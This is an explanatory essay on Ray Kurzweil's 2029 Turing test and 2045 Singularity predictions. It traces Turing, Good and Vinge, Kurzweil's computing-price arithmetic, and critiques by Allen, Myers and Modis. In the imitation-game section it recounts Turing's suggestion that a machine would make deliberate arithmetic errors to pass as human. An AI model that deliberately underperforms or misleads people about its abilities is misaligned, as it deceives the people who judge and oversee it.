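# Kurzweil's Singularity timeline and the Turing test as a milestone

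## The Turing test, the Singularity and Kurzweil's two dates

The Turing test is a test of machine intelligence in which a judge converses by text and must tell a machine from a human. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and author, has predicted since 1999 that a machine will pass it by 2029. Since 2005 he has also predicted a Singularity in 2045, when machine intelligence will drive change faster than humans can follow and humans will merge with their machines. The two dates refer to different events, though people often confuse them, and neither event has a single agreed definition.

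### The imitation game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) began by asking whether machines can think. He thought that answering from the ordinary meaning of the words would amount to taking an opinion poll, so he replaced the question with a parlour game. An interrogator questions a man and a woman, who sit apart and are known only as X and Y, and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator. The woman tries to help, and her best strategy is probably to tell the truth. The answers are typewritten, ideally sent by teleprinter, so that voices give nothing away. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's part.

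Read literally, this has a machine pretending to be a woman. Later in the same paper, however, Turing made the other player a man, and in 1952 he described a machine that tries to pass for a man. The philosopher Jack Copeland (2004), in *The Essential Turing*, concludes that Turing probably never meant the machine to impersonate a woman, and that the man-and-woman game sets the score the machine has to match. Most later versions drop the gender question. In the three-party test, the judge talks to a machine and a real person at the same time and must pick the person, whom Copeland calls the human "foil". Turing also mentioned a two-party test, which he compared to an oral examination, where the judge talks to one partner and says whether it is human or machine.

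Turing restricted the game to text to separate intellectual abilities from physical ones, so that a machine would not lose for lacking skin. The judge may ask about anything, and Turing's sample questions include a request for a sonnet, a chess problem and a sum. Asked to add 34957 to 70764, the player waits about thirty seconds and replies 105621, but the correct answer is 105721. Turing did not comment on the error, but later in the paper he explained that a machine playing the game would make deliberate arithmetic mistakes, since perfect accuracy would give it away.

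Turing left much of the test unspecified. The New Atlantis' *The Trouble with the Turing Test* notes that he didn't say how many judges the machine must convince, what qualifications they need or how long they get. He also gave no numerical pass mark. He asked whether judges would err "as often" as in the man-and-woman game, so nobody can apply his standard without first running that game and counting the errors. These gaps matter for any dated prediction because a short chat with an untrained judge is a far easier test than a long interrogation by an expert.

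### What Turing forecast

In the paper, Turing predicted that in about fifty years it would be possible to program computers to play the imitation game so well that an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. He assumed a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits (roughly 125 megabytes), some 6,000 times that of the Manchester computer he was working with.

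A machine that only just met the forecast would fool the judge in three games out of ten, whereas a judge who guessed blindly between the two players would be wrong in about five. Organisers of later contests have used the 30% figure as a pass mark, though Turing never called it one. In the same passage, he also predicted that by the end of the twentieth century people would be able to speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted.

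In January 1952, Turing gave a much longer estimate for a harder test. In a BBC radio discussion with the mathematician Max Newman and two others, he said it would be "at least 100 years" before a machine stood any chance with, in Newman's phrase, "no questions barred". The philosopher Diane Proudfoot cites the script in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game* and takes this as proof that Turing never expected a machine to pass his test around the year 2000. The two estimates are compatible, because the earlier one was for a five-minute test with an average judge, which the machine would still usually lose. On the 1952 estimate, a machine would pass an unrestricted test no earlier than 2052, which is later than both of Kurzweil's dates.

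The set-up had also changed by then. In the broadcast, which survives in transcript as Turing and Braithwaite's *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (1952), a jury replaces the single judge and gives its verdict many times. "The Turing test" can therefore refer to at least two versions that Turing himself described.

### Three meanings of "Singularity"

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British statistician I. J. Good described the core idea of the Singularity without using the term. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest human in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more probable than not that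 someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before the twentieth century ended.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, attached the word "singularity" to the idea. His own list of writings, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, traces his first printed use of the word to a January 1983 piece in the magazine *Omni*. Vinge (1993) explained the idea more fully in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a talk at a symposium sponsored by NASA. He predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and added that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He saw four ways it might happen: a computer that "wakes up", a large network that does the same, an interface so close that the human user becomes superhuman, or biological improvement of the brain. He called the event a singularity because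 it would be a point "where our models must be discarded". In his view, humans could no more foresee what came next than animals can foresee what humans will do with the world.

Vinge noted that the mathematician John von Neumann had spoken in the 1950s of an approaching "singularity" in human history. To Vinge, von Neumann seemed to mean ordinary technical progress getting ever faster. Vinge himself thought a singularity required a superhuman mind, and that without one there would only be a glut of new technology.

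Kurzweil's version, from *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), lies somewhere between the two. He means a period in which technological change becomes so fast and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly, and he expects people to go through it by merging their intelligence with that of machines. *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a summary by AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, traces the 2045 date largely to projections of computer hardware, combined with a guess at how much computing it would take to disrupt society on a large scale.

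The word "Singularity" therefore covers a feedback process (Good), the arrival of minds beyond human prediction (Vinge) and a merger of humans with their technology on a timetable (Kurzweil). If a laboratory built a plainly superhuman system in 2030, Vinge's Singularity would have arrived, just within the period he predicted, but Kurzweil's would still be fifteen years off. The two also disagree about speed. Vinge thought that superhuman machines would follow soon after human-level ones, and he wrote of what might happen "a month or two (or a day or two)" after the event. He listed merging with machines as one of four routes to the Singularity and suspected it was the easiest, while Kurzweil treats it as part of the Singularity itself. Vinge thought that what came afterward was unknowable and possibly fatal to humanity, whereas Kurzweil has written at length about what life will be like then.

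### How Kurzweil's dates changed

Kurzweil has worked on AI since he was a teenager. According to The New Republic's *The Prophet*, in high school he built and programmed a computer that composed piano music in the style of dead composers, and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky later became his mentor at MIT. His companies developed reading machines for the blind, speech recognition software and music synthesizers.

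His first published forecast for the Turing test was a wide range. In a part of *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990), Kurzweil, in *Passing the Turing Test*, argued that the pass would not come on a single day, and described four levels:

- **Level 1:** programs arguably match people in narrow fields such as chess or medical diagnosis.
- **Level 2:** it is well established that they do so in a wide variety of tasks.
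- **Level 3:** a single system arguably passes the full test, but experts dispute the method.
- **Level 4:** no reasonable person who knows the field doubts that computers can pass.

He thought computers had reached level 1 by 1990. He expected level 2 around 2000, the first reports of level 3 in the following decade, and level 4 "sometime between 2020 and 2070". He also wrote a mock news story about level 3, in which Minsky complains that the judge knew too little about AI and had too little time.

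Kurzweil also claimed that Turing had level 4 in mind for the year 2000. That is hard to reconcile with the 1950 paper, which predicts how an average judge would do after five minutes of questioning. That prediction looks much more like level 3.

*The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) narrowed the range to a single year, 2029. Kurzweil wrote separate chapters of predictions for 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. The 2019 chapter describes "prevalent reports" of computers passing the Turing test, but in trials that fall short of a rigorous standard. In the 2029 chapter, machines pass routinely, though people still argue about how machine intelligence compares with human intelligence. Secondary lists sometimes confuse the two predictions. AGIRecord's *Ray Kurzweil*, an entry in an online collection of missed AI forecasts, gives 2019 as the predicted date for routine passes and marks the prediction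 as incorrect, but Kurzweil's date for that was 2029. The much more modest 2019 prediction should be judged by whether reports of computers passing less rigorous tests were common by then.

*The Singularity Is Near* (2005) introduced the 2045 date for the Singularity, which was not in the 1999 book, and kept 2029 for the Turing test. Kurzweil repeated that the first claims of a pass would be premature and that knowledgeable observers, probably including himself, would debunk them. He added that machines would have crossed the real threshold long before a broad consensus formed. This makes the 2029 prediction harder to check, since a consensus that formed only in the 2030s could still count in his favour. For that reason, his 2002 wager on the date with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor has written rules.

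In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil kept both dates, 2029 after twenty-five years and 2045 after nineteen. His earlier predictions were less consistent than he has made them sound. In *My view on the chatbot claiming to pass the Turing test*, Kurzweil (2014) recalled that his first book had predicted a pass in the first half of the twenty-first century, which omits the last twenty years of the range the book gave. He also moved his prediction of early, disputed reports of a pass from the 2000s in that 1990 book to 2019 in its successor.

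The description of what happens in 2029 has also changed. The publisher's note in the 2024 book credits Kurzweil with predicting that computers would reach "human-level intelligence" by that year, and does not mention the Turing test.

### Three claims under two dates

Kurzweil's forecasts contain three claims, and each needs its own evidence. One is that a machine will pass the Turing test. This claim is about a particular trial and means little until someone specifies the judges, the time limit and the pass mark.

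Another is that a machine will have human-level AI, also called artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means it can match people across intellectual tasks in general. Passing the test is easily mistaken for this, because researchers have long defined both by behaviour. According to *Passed the Turing Test* (2024), the scientists who set out "the AI problem" in 1955 described it as making a machine behave in ways that people would call intelligent in a human. Conversation can touch on almost any subject, but a judge who only chats with a machine never sees it run a laboratory or manage a project for a month. Turing also admitted that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking, but so differently from a person that it would lose the game. Kurzweil assumes that "with the right rules" the test is the right measure of human-level intelligence, so he uses one date for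 both.

The remaining claim, that the Singularity will arrive, requires more than a machine as capable as a person. Good's argument requires a machine that is better than people at designing machines, and each round of improvement must lead to another. Kurzweil's version also requires a technology for joining brains to computers and people willing to use it. He allows sixteen years between human-level AI and the Singularity, a gap he derives mainly from the falling price of computation.

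## Kurzweil's argument for 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil derives both dates from the falling price of computation. He estimates how many calculations per second a human brain performs and projects when a machine with that capacity will be cheap. To get 2029, he adds about a decade for the software. He gets 2045 by extending the price trend until each year's new computers have a billion times the combined capacity of all human brains.

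Kurzweil began studying these trends as an inventor. In *THE SINGULARITY*, a talk published by Edge, he said that most inventors fail because the market isn't ready for them, and that he built mathematical models of technology to time his own products.

### The law of accelerating returns

The law of accelerating returns is Kurzweil's claim that technologies, especially computing, improve exponentially because each advance speeds the next. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) describes two feedback loops. In the first, engineers use their best tools to build better ones, as when they design new chips on existing computers. In the second, people spend more on computing as it becomes more cost-effective, which also speeds progress. The first loop alone would make computing power double at a steady interval, but the two together shorten that interval over time, which Kurzweil calls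 "double" exponential growth.

He put the idea into equations in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*. V is computing power per unit of cost, W is knowledge of how to build computers, and t is time. He assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge grows in proportion to computing power:

V = c₁W and dW/dt = c₂V, so W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t)

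This is ordinary exponential growth. For the second loop, he lets spending on computing, N, grow exponentially as well (N = c₃e^(c₄t)) and makes the growth of knowledge depend on both spending and computing power:

dW/dt = c₂NV, so W = W₀ exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄)e^(c₄t)]

The exponent itself now grows exponentially. This result depends heavily on the assumption of proportionality. If knowledge grew at a rate proportional to its own square, it would become infinite on a definite date, which Kurzweil finds hard to imagine in a world of finite matter and energy. If each advance made the next one harder, growth would be slower than exponential. The algebra doesn't show which assumption is right, so the case for the law depends on the historical record.

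Kurzweil plotted 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century by price-performance, the number of calculations per second that a fixed sum of money buys. He found that this number doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2001.

Moore's law describes only the last part of this curve. Gordon Moore of Intel observed in the 1970s that the number of transistors on a chip was doubling about every 24 months. Kurzweil's curve starts with the machines that processed the 1890 US census and runs through electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, single transistors and integrated circuits. He calls each of these technologies a "paradigm", and Moore's law, which covers integrated circuits, is the fifth. He prefers price-performance to a count of transistors because it includes improvements in overall computer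 design, such as parallel processing.

The longer record matters because Kurzweil agreed that Moore's law would end, by 2019 at the latest. In his view, any single technology follows an S-curve, improving slowly, then quickly, then leveling off as it nears its physical limits. Another technology then takes over, and the successive S-curves add up to a continuing exponential. He counted four such transitions in the history of computing. For the fifth, he expected engineers to build three-dimensional circuits, like the brain's, perhaps from carbon nanotubes.

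Critics often reply that exponential growth always ends, as it did for the rabbits that settlers released in Australia. Kurzweil accepts that computing has a limit but thinks it is very far off. He calculates that a one-kilogram computer could in principle perform 10⁴² calculations per second without producing much heat, and he projects that $1,000 won't buy that much computing power until 2080.

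The past doubling times are measurements, though they depend somewhat on which machines are included in the chart. Everything after the last data point is extrapolation, and the expectation that a new technology will always arrive in time is based on four past cases.

### How much computation equals a brain

To estimate the brain's capacity, Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, took parts of the brain whose work engineers could already imitate and scaled up. He had three examples:

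- **The retina.** One thin layer of it detects edges and motion about ten million times a second. The roboticist Hans Moravec judged from his work on robot vision that a computer needs about 100 instructions for each detection, or 10⁹ a second in all. The brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as that layer, which gives roughly 10¹⁴ instructions per second.
- **Hearing.** Lloyd Watts, who builds computer models of the auditory system, estimated that locating sounds as well as a person does takes 10¹¹ calculations per second. The regions responsible hold at least 0.1% of the brain's neurons, so the whole brain again comes to about 10¹⁴.
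- **The cerebellum.** A University of Texas simulation of 10⁴ neurons needed about 10⁸ calculations per second. Scaled up to 10¹¹ neurons, that is about 10¹⁵.

To be cautious, Kurzweil then adopted 10¹⁶ calculations per second as his figure for a machine that does what the brain does without copying how each cell does it. He estimated that simulating the individual neurons and their connections would take about 10¹⁹ calculations per second, and treated that as an upper bound.

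Other people's estimates fall in a similar region. *Brain limits* multiplies about 10¹⁵ synapses by ten impulses a second to get 10¹⁶. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* uses a different unit, the number of links in a network that signals cross each second, and estimates 0.18 to 6.4 × 10¹⁴, a range of about 35-fold. All of these are informed guesses, because the counts of cells and impulses come from biology but nobody could check the totals against a machine with a brain's abilities.

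*Will our children become cyborgs?* (2024), a blogger's review of *The Singularity Is Nearer*, reports that Kurzweil has since lowered his estimate to 10¹⁴, a hundred times less than in 2005. According to the review, he expects that if 10¹⁴ proves too low, computers able to simulate the protein activity in every neuron will follow "soon" after.

Kurzweil next estimates the year in which $1,000 buys as much computing as one brain. In 2005, a personal computer performed a little over 10⁹ calculations per second, and his chart reached 10¹⁶ in 2025. He moved this date up to around 2020, arguing that specialised chips could give a thousandfold gain and idle computers on the internet another hundredfold or more. The formula in the appendix gives 2023. All three dates now look early if a brain requires 10¹⁶ calculations per second, as he originally estimated. In a review of the 2024 book, David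 Honigmann writes that a dollar buys around 48 billion calculations per second, so $1,000 buys about 5 × 10¹³. That is half of Kurzweil's new figure for a brain and one two-hundredth of his old one.

### The sum behind 2045

For Kurzweil, the Singularity requires more than a machine that matches one brain. To date it, he compares the computing capacity the world produces in a year with the capacity of all human brains. The reconstruction by AI Impacts follows his text closely, and the table lists the same steps with the status of each.

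| Quantity | Early 2030s | Mid-2040s | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculations per second for $1,000 | 10¹⁷, or 10²⁰ with special chips and idle computers | 10²⁶ | Extrapolation from measured prices |
| World spending on computing per year | $10¹² | $10¹² | Extrapolation from about $10¹¹ in 2005 |
| New capacity per year (calculations per second) | 10²⁶ to 10²⁹ | 10³⁵ | Product of the two rows above |
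| Capacity of all human brains | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | Guess: 10¹⁰ people at 10¹⁶ each |
| New capacity divided by human capacity | 1 to 1,000 | 1 billion | Result |

A trillion dollars is a billion times $1,000, so the third row is the first row multiplied by 10⁹. On these figures, the machine capacity added each year in the early 2030s will equal the capacity of all living human brains. Kurzweil thinks machines will already have an advantage by then, since they always run at full capacity and can share what they learn. He doesn't call this the Singularity, because it is not yet "a profound expansion of our intelligence". He sets the Singularity at 2045 because he expects the ratio of new machine capacity to human capacity to reach a billion in the mid-2040s.

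The billionfold ratio is the least supported number in the calculation. AI Impacts points out that it is unclear why this ratio should transform society when the ratios of the early 2030s would not. The number works better as an upper bound, a level by which something drastic should have happened.

Some of Kurzweil's figures are also inconsistent. He gives world spending on computing as more than $100 billion a year in the chapter and as "already about one trillion dollars" in the appendix. The formula in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* doesn't reach 10²⁶ calculations per second for $1,000 until about 2049, and elsewhere in the chapter he gives 2050. These differences amount to a few years at most, which is small for a forecast made four decades ahead.

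The growth rate is a more serious issue. To get from 10¹⁷ in about 2031 to 10²⁶ in 2045, price-performance has to double 30 times in 14 years, or once every five and a half months. Even from the more generous starting point of 10²⁰, it has to double about every eight months. Both rates are much faster than the yearly doubling Kurzweil reported when he wrote the book. The 2045 date therefore requires the second feedback loop, which shortens the doubling time. With a steady yearly doubling, price-performance would reach 10²⁶ between about 2051 and 2061.

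### Why a wrong brain estimate hardly moves the date

The obvious complaint about this calculation is that nobody knows how much computation a brain performs. Kurzweil's reply is the best part of his argument. When a quantity doubles at regular intervals, an error in the target costs only as many years as it takes to double past the error. If the true requirement is k times higher than he thought, the delay is:

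delay = doubling time × log₂(k)

If the brain performs 10¹⁸ calculations per second instead of 10¹⁶, all human brains together perform 10²⁸, and a billion times that is 10³⁷. With spending still at a trillion dollars a year, $1,000 would have to buy 10²⁸ calculations per second. That is a hundred times more than before, or 6.6 doublings. If price-performance doubles every year, the Singularity moves from 2045 to about 2052. If it doubles every sixteen months, the rate Kurzweil now gives in *The Singularity Is Nearer*, the Singularity moves to 2054.

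| Requirement too low by a factor of | Delay if doubling takes 12 months | 16 months | 24 months | Kurzweil's own figure (2005) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7 years | 9 years | 13 years | none given |
| 1,000 | 10 years | 13 years | 20 years | about 8 years |
| 1 million | 20 years | 27 years | 40 years | about 15 years |
| 1 billion | 30 years | 40 years | 60 years | about 21 years |

Kurzweil's delays are shorter because he assumes that the doubling time keeps shrinking. But even if it stayed at sixteen months, a thousandfold error would add only thirteen years. His upper bound of 10¹⁹ is a thousand times his working figure of 10¹⁶, so a critic who insists on simulating every neuron moves the Singularity to about 2058. This objection therefore can't support the view that the Singularity is centuries away.

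The same reasoning applies to errors in world spending or in the choice of a billion as the threshold. With yearly doubling, lowering the threshold to a million would bring the date forward by ten years. The reasoning also explains how Kurzweil could cut his brain estimate a hundredfold and keep both dates, since at sixteen months per doubling the cut shifts a date by only about nine years.

An error in the doubling time matters much more than an error in the estimate of the brain's computing power, because it affects every year of the forecast. Over the 40 years from 2005 to 2045, doubling every year gives 40 doublings and doubling every sixteen months gives 30, which changes the result by a factor of about a thousand. The argument can still work with a very bad estimate of the brain, but only if growth continues at roughly the expected rate.

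### The software: from brain scans to neural networks

A computer with a brain's capacity would not necessarily be intelligent, and Kurzweil said so in 2001, when he called the hardware "a necessary but not sufficient condition". In 2005, he expected the software to take about a decade longer than the hardware. If brain-equivalent hardware cost $1,000 around 2020, human-level machines would arrive at the end of the 2020s, in time to pass the Turing test in 2029.

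He expected most of the methods to come from the brain itself. Researchers would scan it in increasing detail, work out what each region does and write programs that do the same. His 2001 essay described three ways to scan a brain. The crudest is to freeze a dying person's brain, preferably just before death, and examine it in very thin slices. Scanners outside the skull, such as MRI machines, can study living people and were steadily getting sharper. He thought that by 2030, billions of robots the size of blood cells could travel through the brain's capillaries and record it from the inside.

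He had several reasons to think this would be finished in time, one of which was the pace of neuroscience. As AI Impacts reconstructs his argument, Kurzweil held that the resolution of scanning tools was doubling every year (about a thousandfold improvement over ten years), that databases of brain scans and models were doubling about as fast, and that working models followed soon after the data.

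Kurzweil also argued that the problem was limited in size, because the brain's starting design can't be more complicated than a large computer program. The human genome holds about 800 million bytes, most of them redundant, and compresses to between 30 and 100 million. Those bytes have to describe the rest of the body as well as the brain. Much of the brain is also repetitive. The genome specifies the basic wiring of the cerebellum once, and the growing brain repeats it billions of times. Experience later adds far more detail, but he expected a machine to acquire that by learning, as a child does.

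Kurzweil could also point to partial successes, such as Watts's software, which used findings about the auditory system to locate and identify sounds in real time. He concluded that a brain region is often simpler to model than a single neuron, much as a programmer can describe what a computer does without using semiconductor physics.

The scanning trends were measured, but the claim that they would yield the software of intelligence by 2029 was a guess. Researchers can get a sharper picture of the brain without understanding it, and Kurzweil had no measure of how much understanding was needed or how fast it was growing. AI Impacts similarly notes that he argued software would develop quickly but never compared its speed with that of hardware or expressed it in years.

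In his 2024 book, Kurzweil bases his case for 2029 mainly on large neural networks, programs made of many layers of simple connected units. Training adjusts the strength of these connections over many examples until the network gives good answers, without anyone writing rules for it. In 2001, Kurzweil had already suggested training large networks to understand language and then having them read the world's literature, but he thought copying the brain was the more compelling route.

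Kurzweil explains the change by contrasting neural networks with programs that follow hand-written rules. Each added rule can interact with all the others. Ten rules can combine in 1,023 ways and a hundred rules in more than 10³⁰, so beyond some point each correction causes more mistakes than it fixes. A network avoids this problem and lets people "solve problems without understanding them". Frank Rosenblatt, who built an early network called the Perceptron, told Kurzweil in 1964 that adding more layers would overcome its limitations. Rosenblatt died before he could test the idea, and for decades computers were too slow for networks with many layers. By Kurzweil's figures, the price-performance of computing rose about 2.8 billion-fold between 1969 and 2016, and by the mid-2010s researchers could afford to train such networks.

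This version of the argument is stronger in one respect. In 2005, Kurzweil needed two separate trends, cheaper computers and a rapidly improving science of the brain, to arrive at about the same time. Now cheaper computing largely provides what he expected from brain science, because it allows larger networks to be trained, and these have turned out to be more capable. He had also expected that AI would need to reach a wide variety of intellectual achievements by about 2020 to pass the Turing test by 2029, and he cites results that include the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, the board game Go, radiology and drug discovery.

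The change also weakens the link between the brain estimate and the date. When the plan was to reproduce the brain region by region, 10¹⁶ calculations per second was at least an estimate of what the finished program would need. A neural network is not a copy of a brain, so it may need much more or much less. It also has to be trained, and the 2005 calculation did not include the computation needed for training.

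Kurzweil's 2045 date also depends on humans merging with computers. He expects people to begin connecting the upper layers of their brains to the cloud during the 2030s, and to have extended their minds "many millions-fold" by 2045. Cheap computing would supply the capacity, but the connection depends on progress in nanotechnology and brain surgery, which the price-performance curve doesn't measure.

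## The case that the dates have no sound basis

Kurzweil's critics dispute what he infers from his record of past computer prices, though few dispute the record itself. He inferred that brain science would keep pace with hardware, that an exponential trend would run for decades more, that cheap computing would turn into intelligence, and that the result would transform the economy. Kurzweil had heard most of these objections early on. In a 2012 reply to the forecaster Theodore Modis, he explained that he wrote *The Singularity Is Near* to answer critics of his 1999 book, who had said that Moore's law would end, that software was "stuck in the mud" and that the brain was too complicated.

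### The complexity brake

Paul Allen, who co-founded Microsoft and founded an institute for brain research, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves made the best-known objection to the 2045 date. In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), they accepted that a singularity might happen one day but thought it would be "a very long time coming".

AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* lays out Allen and Greaves's argument that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware. To get the software, researchers must understand the brain in scientific detail, find a way to duplicate brains, or build something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought none of these was likely by 2045.

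Allen and Greaves spent most of their effort on the first route because Kurzweil was relying on it. As scientists go deeper into a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge to describe it and have to extend their theories in more complicated ways. Allen and Greaves called this the "complexity brake". They compared neuroscience with nuclear fusion and cancer research, where progress is irregular and the important breakthroughs don't arrive when people predict them. They argued that Kurzweil's timetable would need brain science to accelerate massively, while the complexity brake slows it down.

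Suppose that research tools double in power every year, as Kurzweil claimed for brain scanning, but that each step in understanding takes twice as much work as the last. Researchers would then complete about one step a year, so understanding would grow linearly even though the tools improved exponentially.

Kurzweil (2011) replied a week later in *Kurzweil responds*, complaining that Allen and Greaves had cited only his 2001 essay and seemed not to have read his book. His main argument was that the brain must be much more repetitive than they supposed, since the genome is far too small to hold a unique design for every circuit. He argued that once researchers understand one module of the cortex, they understand most of what the others do.

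Others defended the date by arguing that meeting it doesn't require understanding the brain. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, pointed out that people can model and simulate systems they don't understand, so a good enough scan of a brain might be sufficient. This second of the three routes replaces a scientific problem with a very large engineering one. Nobody has yet scanned a whole human brain in the necessary detail, let alone run a simulation from the scan.

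In 2011 neither side could show that it was right. Allen and Greaves never estimated how strong the "complexity brake" was, and Kurzweil's figures for scanner resolution don't measure understanding. AI Impacts treated the key claims as open questions. Since 2011, most of the progress has come from the third route, building AI from scratch. Allen and Greaves had given it little chance because the AI programs of their day were narrow and brittle.

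### The size of the genome

Kurzweil's reply to Allen relied on an inference that had already caused a dispute. At a conference in August 2010, he estimated how much information it takes to specify a brain. The genome compresses to about 50 million bytes, and he assigned half of that to the brain. Those 25 million bytes amount to roughly a million lines of code. Press reports turned this into a prediction that scientists would reverse-engineer the brain by 2020.

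PZ Myers, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, Morris, objected in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain* that the genome mostly specifies proteins and when cells make them, and is not a program for a brain. A protein's function depends on how it folds, which other proteins it interacts with and what the neighbouring cells are doing. Myers argued that deriving a working brain from the sequence would first require solving most of developmental biology.

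Kurzweil said that he had never proposed to derive the brain's design from the genome, and that his estimate was two decades, not one. He said he had used the genome only to show that the design can't require trillions of lines of code. Myers (2010) replied in *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain* that the genome is a seed, and that the activities and interactions that follow add more and more information, so the seed's size does not limit the complexity of the result.

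Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) pointed out that the two agreed on more than they admitted, since neither thought anyone could reverse-engineer the brain from its genome. It also criticised Kurzweil for promising only to work out the brain's "basic functions", a goal so vague that he could claim to have met it at almost any time.

Kurzweil has the better case on the narrow question of information. The laws of chemistry are the same in every embryo, so development can turn a short description into an intricate object without each detail being specified. But a short description can be very hard to find, and its consequences can be very hard to work out. The rules of chess fit on a page, and people have studied the game for centuries. The 25 million bytes therefore limit the length of the brain's starting instructions, but they are no basis for estimating how many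 years it will take to understand what those instructions produce, which is the estimate Kurzweil needed.

Programmers can now define and train a large neural network with a fairly short program, and the trained network contains billions of numerical settings that nobody wrote. Kurzweil was right that a compact design plus learning can produce broad abilities, but Myers was also right that the size of the design is a poor guide to the complexity of the finished system.

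### Exponentials and S-curves

Modis, a physicist who forecasts technology for a living, attacked the curves themselves. Modis (2006), in *The Singularity Myth*, reviewed Kurzweil's book for a forecasting journal and admitted that he gave up on it around page 150. His main claim is that nothing in nature grows exponentially for long. Growth follows an S-curve, usually the logistic function, which Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, writes as:

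X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−α(t − t₀)))

M is the ceiling, t₀ is the midpoint and α sets how steep the curve is. The growth rate is proportional to both the current size and the room left below the ceiling. Early on, nearly all of that room remains, so the curve is almost exactly exponential.

The table shows why no one can tell from early data which curve a technology is on. All three columns start at 1 and at first double every period.

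| Periods elapsed | Pure exponential | S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000 | S-curve with a ceiling of 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 15.8 | 16.0 |
| 6 | 64 | 60 | 64 |
| 8 | 256 | 204 | 256 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 1,023 |
| 14 | 16,384 | 943 | 16,120 |

After six doublings, the first S-curve is only 6% below the exponential. Someone whose measurements were off by 10% would not notice the difference, even though the quantity can grow only by a further factor of about 17. After ten doublings, the curve is at half the exponential, and it hardly grows after that. The second S-curve still looks like an exponential at that point. A forecaster who had only the first few rows could not tell whether the ceiling was a thousand, a million or nonexistent.

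A good statistical fit does little to support the dates. Kurzweil printed R² on his charts to show how closely the data followed an exponential. Modis objected that R² can be nearly perfect even when the curve describes the data badly. He fitted an S-curve to US economic output, which Kurzweil had drawn as an exponential, and the S-curve fitted about three times better by a stricter measure of error.

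Kurzweil replied that he had made the point about S-curves himself, "in almost the same language". Aaronson (2008), in *The Singularity Is Far*, agrees that he had, though Aaronson doubts the forecast. Kurzweil again argued that new technologies replace old ones, and added that many of Modis's examples, such as car accidents, AIDS deaths and population, are not information technologies and so have no bearing on his law. He also calculated from the physics of computation that computing can improve by another factor of trillions before it reaches its final ceiling, about as much as it has improved already.

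Modis argued that even when one technology succeeds another, their small S-curves add up to a larger one, which also levels off. Kurzweil called this irrelevant, though the two men agree that there is a ceiling and differ on its height.

Modis tried to calculate the ceiling from what Kurzweil calls the "knee" of the curve, the stage at which growth starts to look explosive. In his 2012 examples, growth processes reached this stage at 7 to 13% of their ceiling, so they could grow at most fourteenfold from there. In 2006 he had used a looser limit of a hundredfold and concluded that supercomputers would never exceed 10²⁵ calculations per second, whereas Kurzweil expected 10⁵⁰ or more. Relying on the knee is the weakest part of Modis's case, because a bend that depends on the scale of the graph can't be used to find a physical limit. Modis himself says that an exponential has no knee and that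 the apparent bend moves whenever someone changes the scale.

His own forecasts suffer from the problem in the table. Partial data are as poor a guide to the ceiling of an S-curve as to the future of an exponential. In a 2012 chapter, he put the ceiling for internet use at 72% of people in the United States and not much above 67% in the European Union. Use in both has since passed 90%. In the same chapter, an S-curve fitted to world population since the time of Christ levels off at 1.75 trillion people, while one fitted to the twentieth century alone does so at about 9 billion.

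In his comment on the chapter, printed alongside Kurzweil's, Vernor Vinge wrote that the important questions are how much computation and software superhuman intelligence requires and whether progress will reach that level. A Singularity is still possible if progress follows an S-curve that flattens above it, and neither Modis's curves nor Kurzweil's can show where the level is.

One of Modis's criticisms seriously weakens the case for the 2045 date. Kurzweil's "double" exponential, in which the doubling time keeps shrinking, appears only when he divides performance by price. Modis thinks that performance and price each follow an S-curve, and dividing one by the other need not give anything like a double exponential. If the doubling time stayed at sixteen months, the Singularity would fall not in 2045 but between about 2058 and 2071.

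Another weakness is that the 2045 date depends on a threshold Kurzweil chose. The writer Kevin Kelly had argued that on an exponential curve the singularity always seems near, whatever the date. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, answered that the word refers to the event horizon of a black hole, beyond which outsiders can hardly see, rather than to a point where some quantity becomes infinite. That answers the mathematical objection, but it also confirms that no feature of the curve corresponds to 2045.

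### The list of milestones

*The Singularity Is Near* opens with charts of major events in cosmic and human history, from the Big Bang to the internet. The events come closer together over time, which Kurzweil presents as evidence that evolution and technology have been accelerating all along. Modis was well placed to criticise these charts because he had collected the data.

Modis had gathered lists of milestones from sources such as Carl Sagan's "Cosmic Calendar" and the Nobel laureate Paul Boyer. Boyer gave no dates, so Modis supplied them. Another list was Modis's own guesses, and one came from an assignment that a biology professor had posted online for a class. Modis had warned readers that some of the lists were not independent. He wrote in his review that Kurzweil then added one more list, an average of thirteen of the others, and claimed fifteen independent sources.

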